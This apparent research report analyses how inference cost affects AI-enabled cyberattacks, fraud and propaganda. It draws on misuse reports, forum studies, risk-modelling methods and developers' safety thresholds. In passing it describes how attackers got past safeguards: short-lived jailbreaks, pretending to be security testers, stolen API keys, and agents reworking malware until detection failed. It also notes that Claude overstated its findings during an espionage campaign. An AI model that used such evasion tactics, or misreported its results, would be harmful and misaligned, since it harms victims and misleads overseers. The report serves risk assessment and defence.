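Price matters more once a model's weights are public, because somebody has to pay for the machines that run it. Irregular hosted GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, on its own for the tests in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier.

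If each parameter takes up one byte, GLM-5.2 needs at least 750 gigabytes of fast memory and Kimi K3 needs at least 2,800, not counting memory for the text being processed. With 80 gigabytes per chip, GLM-5.2 needs at least 10 chips and Kimi K3 at least 35. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, those chips would cost $720 a day for GLM-5.2 and $2,520 a day for Kimi K3.

Renting chips costs the same whether they are busy or idle. At AISI's figure of $46 for a 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2, an attacker would need about 16 such runs a day before renting became cheaper, assuming the chips could handle that many. A large fraud operation might have enough work to keep them busy, but someone with a single target probably wouldn't.

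Price still affects access, because an attacker with little money may have to use a hosted model, and the company hosting it can monitor them and close their account. Someone with $50 may be able to afford a run on a hosted service, while running the same model privately costs several hundred dollars a day. That cost would keep some teenagers from running the model privately, but hardly any organised criminals.

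Price also limits the scale of attacks by groups that can host a model. A group with $5,000 a day could rent enough chips to run six copies of GLM-5.2 and attack several networks at once. If the rent fell by half, it could run 13 copies. Whether it would run that many depends on how many targets it has and how many people it needs to deal with successful break-ins.

The hardware barrier may not last long for any particular ability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. Epoch AI used general tests, and a long attack on a network may need a larger model than those tests do. But if the same lag held for hacking, an ability that today requires a rack of rented chips would run on a gaming computer by the end of 2027, and the attacker would pay for little more than electricity.

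## What limited attackers in recorded cases?

An attacker who can run a capable model at home may still lack something else they need. Recorded cases give some evidence of whether attackers lacked money, skill, access to a model, or organisation, which here means finding people, trusting them, dividing the work and handling the proceeds.

### What criminals tell each other

The broadest evidence comes from online forums where people trade hacking tools, stolen accounts and advice. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for AI-related words. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They closely analysed about 3,200 of these and later added a smaller sample that runs to 10 July 2026.

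Until the end of 2025, most people who got useful code from models already knew how to program. Novices got little from models and did better with ready-made scripts, which forum members sell, or give away once the scripts become less effective. Cheaper inference doesn't save money for a novice who can get a script for free.

Some forum members did run short of money. They hit usage limits, looked for cheap premium accounts and asked for free access to chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime. Lower prices would let these people use models more, but few of those who got access described any success. The apparent developers of one of these crime chatbots admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary one. Mainstream models' refusals also limited access, because after late 2024 most methods of getting round them worked for a week at most.

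Hughes and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot can replace the forums as a way into crime. Newcomers value the company and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge, and many dislike the idea of talking to an AI instead. If people become criminals through this kind of community, cheap instruction from AI will produce fewer new criminals than one would predict from its price.

Writing code is also a small part of running a criminal business, which requires people to maintain servers, deal with customers and turn the proceeds into usable money. The researchers found no market for AI services that would do this work, although existing software could in theory have automated much of it. Criminals adopted AI most in schemes that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. But income per spam website was falling, partly because search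 engines had begun to display answers directly, so operators produced more pages to compensate.

From January 2026, forum members took up AI coding tools in large numbers, but novices still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from them. Members often announced that they had finished software with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Finding someone to pay for the program, rather than writing it, was now what limited them. Members mostly used agents for routine administration and running fake accounts.

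The 2026 sample ends about seven weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were released, so it can't show what forum members did with a downloadable model that builds complete exploits. It also leaves out invitation-only groups. The researchers argue that if AI had transformed hacking, sellers would have offered tools and guides on the forums, as they did after earlier changes. That argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but a small group with an effective method has good reason to keep it secret.

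Anthropic's records of banned accounts seem at first to contradict the finding about skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation.

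The score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. It measures how worrying the use was, not whether an attack would succeed, so skill could matter a great deal for success but have little effect on the score. Most of these users wanted help with preparation, with 69% using the model to develop tools and only 6.5% using it to move through a network they had entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

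### A lone extortionist and a state's hackers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more. Claude looked for ways in, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the demands, and wrote the notes.

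Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. The number of victims supports this for the break-ins. But the criminal had given Claude detailed written instructions on how to attack a network, which a complete beginner probably couldn't have written. Anthropic reports what he demanded but not what anyone paid, so the case doesn't show that he could collect the money as well as a team could.

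The price of inference probably did not limit the attacker. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 costs $85. At that price, ten runs on each of the 17 victims would have cost $14,450, about a fifth of a single $75,000 payment.

The same report has a clearer case of a model making up for missing skill. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, including well-paid engineering jobs. They appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude, whereas earlier operatives had needed extensive training. But they worked for a government, which could provide the organisation that a lone fraudster would have to build.

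In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People picked the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

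If people still do 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can handle five to ten times as many operations as before. Cheaper inference can't raise that limit, because it doesn't reduce the work people do. A more reliable model might, because the attackers had to check Claude's results, which often overstated what it had found and sometimes included passwords that didn't work.

Hughes and colleagues treat the case cautiously and cite a rebuttal that points to the operation's high failure rate. The attackers were a well-resourced state group, so money probably didn't limit them. To get Claude's help, they had to pretend to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and they lost that help when Anthropic banned their accounts. They also passed some of their access to other teams, so this highly automated operation was still part of a larger organisation.

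### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The last column of the table is inferred from the details of each case.

| Operation | Reported scale | What seems to have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage team linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations targeted | Choosing targets and refining the automated system |
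| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | One breach gave access to data from about 200 other organisations | Turning stolen data into money |
| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | People for hands-on break-ins |
| Lone French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered | Access to stolen accounts |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Access to an unreleased model |
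| French advertising agency selling propaganda | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Finding readers |

None of these operations seems to have stopped because inference cost too much. The activist paid nothing because he used stolen access keys for a month. The ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's keys when they found them. The extortionist who attacked the AI companies had earlier sought $1.5 to $2.5 million from another victim or from buyers of its data. He tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

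Agents saved these attackers a lot of work. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The Russian team had agents test its malicious software against security products and rebuild it until the products could no longer detect it. People kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more automation didn't always mean more harm.

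Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The two undergraduates are weak evidence for this, because both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The activist is better evidence, because he used a previously unknown flaw and built a searchable database of tens of millions of leaked records by himself. But nobody measured what any of them could have done without AI, so the cases don't show how much the model added to the attacker's own ability.

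The advertising agency spread its articles over about 70 invented news sites and promoted them with more than 300 fake accounts, but few real people responded. If each article took 1,500 tokens at GPT-5.5's output price of $30 per million, the whole set cost about $400 to write. A tenfold price cut would have saved about $360 but brought no more readers. Propaganda in the report reached the most people when a broadcaster carried it, as in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-run operation used a local radio station.

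Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly reports that AI hasn't given propaganda campaigns any breakthrough ability. It also describes an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, the first such attack that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were working together to use it against many victims at once. The flaw let them skip only the second step of a login, so they still needed each victim's username and password. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, which may have stopped the attack before it began.

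Google infers from the code's style, including its textbook explanations and an invented severity score, that a model helped write it. Google also found attackers cycling through automatically created accounts and free trials to use premium models. They evidently preferred not to pay, and a lower price might spare them this effort. But they also wanted anonymity and a way past usage limits, which a price cut wouldn't give them.

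### Who appears in these records

A developer's list of misuse cases includes only people who got access to its models, so the absence of people who couldn't afford them is poor evidence that price deters nobody. These lists also miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, and they may overrepresent careless attackers, such as one ShinyHunters affiliate who exposed the address of his own server.

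Anthropic says it chose notable and new cases rather than typical ones. Once propaganda leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public information to judge what happened next. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat. Outside sources support some of the 2026 cases. Microsoft had already described the Russian team's attacks on hotel networks, and an investigative group had alerted Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic.

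Victims also bias the record, because an organisation that quietly pays a ransom has little reason to tell anyone. The forums overrepresent beginners who ask for help in public, so they probably understate what the best criminals can do. Neither kind of record shows how many people tried to misuse a model and gave up, a number needed to estimate the effect of price.

### Cheap attacks that few people attempt

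Terrorist plots are an older test of whether low cost leads to frequent attacks. In *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, Oftedal (2015) studied how 40 cells paid for their plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. She estimates that three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, and a few cost less than $1,000 because the attackers needed only a knife or an axe. The most common source of money was members' own salaries and savings, and half of the cells had no outside funding.

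The records behind her study contain only 123 jihadist plots in Western Europe in those 20 years, about six a year, including plots that never got beyond preparation. Cost can't explain why there were so few, because millions of people there could have raised $10,000. Very few people wanted to carry out such an attack, and the police caught some of those who did. In the formula for expected harm, *N* was small because of motive, so making an attack even cheaper would have added few attackers.

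Although the recorded attacks cost little, money may still have limited the harm from each attack more than the number of attacks. A cell with $5,000 plans an attack that costs $5,000, and it might have planned something worse with $500,000. But a larger budget doesn't reliably lead to a more destructive attack. Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and apparently harmed nobody with its biological weapons.

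Oftedal also found that cells adapted when funding became harder to get. After 2001, fewer received money from international terrorist organisations, probably because governments had tightened financial controls, and more paid for their plots from legal income. Her figures cover only what a cell spent on its own attack. Running the organisations behind some of these cells, with their recruiters and training camps, is generally thought to cost far more. A fall in costs could also affect fraud much more than terrorism, because fraudsters are numerous and attack for profit.

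### Can agents replace accomplices?

Every accomplice has to be paid and also adds risk. Suppose that each member of a ten-person gang has an independent 5% chance of getting arrested, informing on the others or running off with the money. The chance that nobody does is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If agents replace six technical members, the chance for the remaining four is about 81%. The gang becomes safer as well as cheaper to run, and once the agents can do the work, the added safety doesn't depend on the price of a token.

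Agents could also free criminals from suppliers they can't trust. Criminals already buy services from each other, such as access to a network that somebody else has broken into. Someone who runs their own agent doesn't have to trust a hired hacker, but if they buy access to it from a criminal reseller, they have to trust the reseller instead. Hughes and colleagues saw more scams among forum members in 2026, generally involving fake offers of access to Claude. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

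The political activist is the strongest case for agents as replacements. He published what he stole, so he didn't need anyone to sell it or launder money. The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money, and they maintained sales channels, ran a shop for stolen card details and negotiated with victims. An extortionist who is paid in cryptocurrency can avoid the money mules that Herley described, but he still has to convert the cryptocurrency into spendable money without revealing his identity.

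Some of this work is becoming easier to automate. The extortionist who attacked AI companies had bots open accounts on financial exchanges and pass the identity checks, then kept the accounts for later use. The Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts, score its staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. This helped a manager control more staff but did not replace the staff.

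Other parts of an operation still need equipment or people. Since January 2026, forum members have talked much more about phone farms, collections of real mobile phones that make fake accounts appear to belong to different people. Platforms check which device an account uses, so an operator who wants thousands of accounts has to buy or rent the phones, however little the text costs.

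## How should cost enter a risk estimate or a release decision?

Past crimes are a poor guide to a model that nobody has released yet, so anyone deciding whether to release it has to estimate attacks that haven't happened. One method for doing this, published by the non-profit SaferAI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), estimates yearly harm from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. These are the four factors in *N* × *a* × *p* × *h*.

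The method has six steps. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each into the four factors, and estimate the factors for a world without useful AI. They then choose tests that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how each factor would change if a model passed them, and combine the answers into a range of possible harm.

### One gang in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In one scenario, gangs of about ten people, each with about $1 million, use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees.

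| Factor | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt locks the victim's files | about 10% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | about 30% |
| Average ransom sought | $100,000 |

Multiplying these gives about 60 payments and $6 million in ransoms a year. The full model adds the victims' recovery costs. The 10% comes from multiplying the chances of five successive steps. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its software, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of locking the files, for a combined chance of about 11%.

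Most of these numbers are uncertain. The number of gangs could be from 1 to 40, and the attempts per gang from 75 to 500. The method therefore repeatedly draws random values from each expert's range and reports the spread of the results.

Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario. For each factor, they gave the value they would expect if a model could solve a particular hacking task and every easier one. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A language model playing five kinds of security expert supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios and another set for the ransomware scenario. For ransomware, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

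### Where a price change would enter

This method doesn't account for the cost of solving its hacking tasks, so two models that solve the same tasks get the same risk estimate, even if one costs ten times as much to run.

Murray and colleagues account for cost mainly in their estimate of the number of attempts. In the ransomware scenario, they concluded that money doesn't limit attempts, because hardware and software cost only a few thousand dollars a month and the gang's supplier is paid a share of the ransoms. The limit is staff time. They assumed that half of attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days, so the average attempt takes one person a little over four days. They rounded this up to five, which means six people could make six attempts a week. They then halved that rate because people have to wait for each other, giving about 150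 attempts a year. They settled on 200 after comparing this with two higher estimates, one based on records of past attacks and the other on how often a gang needs a payout to stay together.

If the gang added a run of 100 million tokens to each attempt, at AISI's price of $85 per run for Opus 4.5, the 200 runs would cost $17,000 a year, less than 2% of the gang's resources. A tenfold price cut would save $15,300 but would not change the number of attempts that staff time allows. An agent that halved the staff work per attempt would raise that number from 150 to 300.

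The number of attempts per attacker was not the factor that changed most in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. This is only weak evidence that price doesn't matter, because the question was about more capable models, not cheaper ones. The simulated experts' estimates were also up to 70% lower than the human experts' for quantities such as the number of attempts, which price would affect.

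The human experts disagreed about attempts too. Some expected AI to take over the most time-consuming technical work, while others thought gangs would hold back to avoid attention. One argument about the number of gangs was that the main barrier isn't technical. The ransomware group LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and cheaper inference doesn't reduce the deposit.

To include price properly, an analyst would have to extend SaferAI's method with an estimate of how a lower price would change the number of attackers and attempts, and with a test score measured at a budget the attacker can afford instead of the budget the tester chose.

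### Costly stages and fixed budgets

Rodriguez, Popa and others at Google DeepMind (2025) start from cost instead in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. According to Murray and colleagues, the DeepMind team used more than 12,000 real incidents to choose typical attacks, and asked experts which stages take at least 10% of an attacker's total resources. The team calls these stages bottlenecks and measures how much AI reduces the cost of each.

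Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work, including 40 to move through the network and 5 to write emails. If AI makes the network stage ten times faster, the attacker saves 36 hours. The same speedup in writing emails saves 4.5 hours. A stage's cost includes everything it requires, so a lower token price matters only if inference is a large part of that cost.

Probability-based and cost-based estimates can each miss gains that the other would include. SaferAI doesn't ask experts to re-estimate steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. If an agent cuts such a step from two weeks to an hour, the gain can appear only in the number of attempts. A cost-based method would measure that gain directly, but it works poorly for a step that nobody could complete before, because there was no finite cost to reduce. Murray and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary but prefer probabilities,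 partly because costs require converting time, money and knowledge into one unit.

A third approach fixes the test budget. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum standard for when developers must strengthen their safeguards. A model would reach the lowest hacking threshold if it completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, with a budget of 100 million tokens.

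Fixing the token budget makes developers' results comparable and stops a developer from staying under the threshold by testing with fewer tokens. But the same number of tokens costs far more with some models than with others. If a model's price falls tenfold, an attacker can afford ten times as many tokens, while the test result stays the same. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never finishes at 100 million tokens might finish with more.

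Their rule also has a statistical flaw. It requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the outcome. But any success meets that requirement, and even one success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A model that finishes 5% of the time also has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs and staying below the threshold.

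Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm in dollars. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage, then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. For a public release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they estimate $67.9 billion of added harm a year, 73% of it from low-skill attacks such as phishing. The total is very rough because the inputs are mostly their own assumptions and they count no benefit from defenders' use of AI.

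Price can sensibly enter the calculation through its effect on the added harm. To keep that harm below $1 billion, a developer's restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. If cheaper inference doubled the added harm from a public release, the limit would fall to about 0.7%, so the model would need stricter safeguards even if it were no more capable.

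### A cheaper model or a more capable one

Suppose a developer is considering two new models. Model A can do exactly what existing models can but costs a tenth as much to run. Model B costs the same as existing models but completes a step that none of them could. Which one adds more risk depends on the threat and on how strongly the number of attempts responds to price. Let *ε* measure that response, so that a tenfold price cut multiplies attempts by

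$$10^{\varepsilon}$$

If *ε* is 0, attempts don't change. If it is 1, they rise tenfold, as they would if attackers spent a fixed sum entirely on inference. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Mass fraud | Stealthy intrusion | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Harm per success | $500 | $5 million | 10,000 deaths |
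| Expected harm per year | $500,000 | $2 million | 1 death |
| Assumed *ε* | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected harm with Model A | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 1 death |
| Chance of success with Model B | 0.15% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Expected harm with Model B | $750,000 | $20 million | 4 deaths |
| *ε* at which A and B are equally harmful | 0.18 | 1 | 0.6 |

For mass fraud, Model A adds more harm. Existing models can already write the messages, so Model B's new step improves the odds of success only a little, while Model A's lower price leads to five times as many attempts. But if spam filters and a shortage of accounts held *ε* to 0.1, attempts would rise by only 26%, and Model B would add more harm.

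For the stealthy intrusion, Model B is far worse. Model A would match it only if the lower price increased attempts from 20 a year to 200. Such an increase is unlikely for a team that wants a few particular targets and may lose its access after one mistake.

The biological case assumes that a group has a 20% chance of getting its plan right and a 0.5% chance of completing the physical work. Model B raises the chance of a correct plan to 80%, which makes success four times as likely, but it would add nothing if the chance of completing the physical work were zero. Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of chain and note that large gains in planning may do little while the physical stages remain very hard. They judged the evidence on biological attacks too limited to set a numerical threshold, partly because there are almost no past attempts to check the estimates against.

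Model A adds no harm in this case because inference was already a tiny part of the cost and few people want to carry out such an attack. It would be as harmful as Model B only if its lower price made attempts four times as common.

A single value of *ε* is a simplification. When a scheme is just short of profitable, a small price cut can take it from no attempts to a million. Model B's effect may also be larger than the table shows, because a better chance of success can attract more attackers. SaferAI's method also leaves out that connection.

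The effects of the two kinds of change also multiply. With existing models, a tenfold price cut adds about $0.5 million to the expected harm from intrusions. If Model B is already available, the same cut adds about $5 million, because each extra attempt is ten times as likely to succeed. A developer deciding whether to release Model B therefore has to consider the harm that will be added when it gets cheaper.

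### What the developers' thresholds require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording in July 2026.

| Framework | Hacking | Biological weapons | Mention of cost or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 and 3.2 (2026) | No threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher level for expert-backed teams | Describes the expert-backed teams as "moderately resourced" |
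| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks; a higher level for attacks on well-defended systems without human help | Meaningful help to novices; a higher level for new threats or fully automated work | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm | Enough help to add severe expected harm | Limits the biological threshold to "low to medium resourced actors" |

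None of these thresholds includes a price or a budget, but the wording of some leaves more room for cost than others. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold depends on added harm, so a model could in principle reach it just by being cheap enough to cause many more attacks. OpenAI's lower hacking threshold refers to removing bottlenecks, and cost can be one. However, a model can reach it only by automating whole attacks or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws. Model A wouldn't newly reach that threshold, because existing models can do everything it can.

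Anthropic's biological thresholds require the developer to argue that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. A lower price could be part of that argument. Anthropic had no hacking threshold that price or ability could trigger, but it restricted Mythos Preview anyway. OpenAI did have a hacking threshold, which led it to add safeguards to GPT-5.5, although that model finished The Last Ones less often than Mythos Preview.

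### When a model improves after release

Each of these thresholds depends on what a model can do when the developer tests it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argue in *Position* that a judgement based on such tests can go out of date even if the model does not change. They describe three main causes.

Users can get more capability from a model than its developer did in three ways. They can use more compute for inference. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models when it generated many answers and repeatedly combined them. Users can also build better software around the model. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a debugger and a code browser, found a previously unknown flaw in real software. Finally, users may have access to something the developer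 didn't, such as a government's classified data.

The first two are cheap compared with training a model. Working out a good harness takes expertise, but once someone publishes it, anyone can copy it. Developers try to allow for such improvements in their tests, but they can't anticipate every tool and method that users will later invent.

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the underlying model still sets the limit. They reply that even if the limit stays the same, more people can reach dangerous abilities as cheap methods spread. AISI's results partly support the objection, since extra tokens helped older models less than newer ones. But those results also mean that a test with a small budget underestimates the most capable models most.

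They propose that developers assess what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, and test the model again after release. They also suggest that cloud companies could watch for unusual computing patterns, though they doubt that misuse would stand out. A run that costs $85 almost certainly wouldn't stand out. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if other companies took on some of the responsibility. That is a reason to examine the proposals about who should be responsible, but it doesn't affect the evidence that models improve after release.

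### What better testing would cost

A developer could publish the whole curve of score against spending instead of one score. This needn't cost much more than the usual test, because a run of 100 million tokens also provides the results for every smaller budget. The expense comes from repeating the run. A hundred runs at $85 each cost $8,500, and if five succeeded, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

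The curve would also apply to only one harness, and an attacker with a better harness would get better results at every budget. Publishing the curve could help criminals choose the cheapest model for an attack. A developer could reduce that danger by giving the details to government testers and publishing only a summary.

Test budgets could instead depend on the type of attacker. Murray and colleagues give budgets for three types, and the table converts each budget into a number of 100-million-token runs at $85 per run. The last column uses the rule that if every run fails, the cost per success is probably more than a third of the money spent.

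| Attacker | Budget | Runs that budget buys | Spending without a success that suggests the attack costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur working for several days | $1,000 | 11 | $3,000 |
| One to three criminals | $10,000 | 117 | $30,000 |
| About ten professionals | $1 million | about 11,800 | $3 million |

Testing what amateurs could do with a model is cheap. Testing one attack at the level of a professional gang could cost $3 million, so developers would have to extrapolate from tests with smaller budgets. A dollar budget also leaves out professionals' knowledge and the tools they have built. A fair test would need experts to run the model, which costs more. A dollar budget also doesn't apply to someone using a stolen account, because they aren't paying for the tokens.

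Irregular proposes reporting how much was spent on unsolved tasks. This would cost almost nothing, since the tester already has the bill, and it would make some reassuring results look much weaker. For example, a developer that reports no successes in ten runs at $85 each has spent $850. That suggests only that a success costs more than about $300, which an amateur could afford. But high spending doesn't prove that a test was thorough, because a bad harness can waste any amount of money. The report would also need to separate failures from refusals.

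Developers could also re-test their models as prices fall. At Epoch's average rate, the number of tokens available for a fixed sum doubles about every three months. At the slower rate for software repair, it doubles about every five months. Both rates include the effect of switching to newer models, so the price of running any one model probably falls more slowly. Re-testing takes staff time as well as tokens, and a schedule based on price would miss sudden improvements in tools. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public benchmarks and code-sharing sites for such improvements.

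A developer's options after a bad test result depend on how it released the model. The developer of a closed model sets its price, so it can test before each price cut and tighten the safeguards if necessary. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, so a test after release would only warn defenders.

Before publishing weights, a developer could instead test with ten times the budget it expects attackers to have. If prices fell at those two rates, that margin would last between 11 and 18 months. For the amateur, the developer would test against a budget of $10,000 instead of $1,000, and would have to spend about $30,000 on each attack without a success. For the professional gang, the same margin would cost about $30 million per attack, which few developers would pay.
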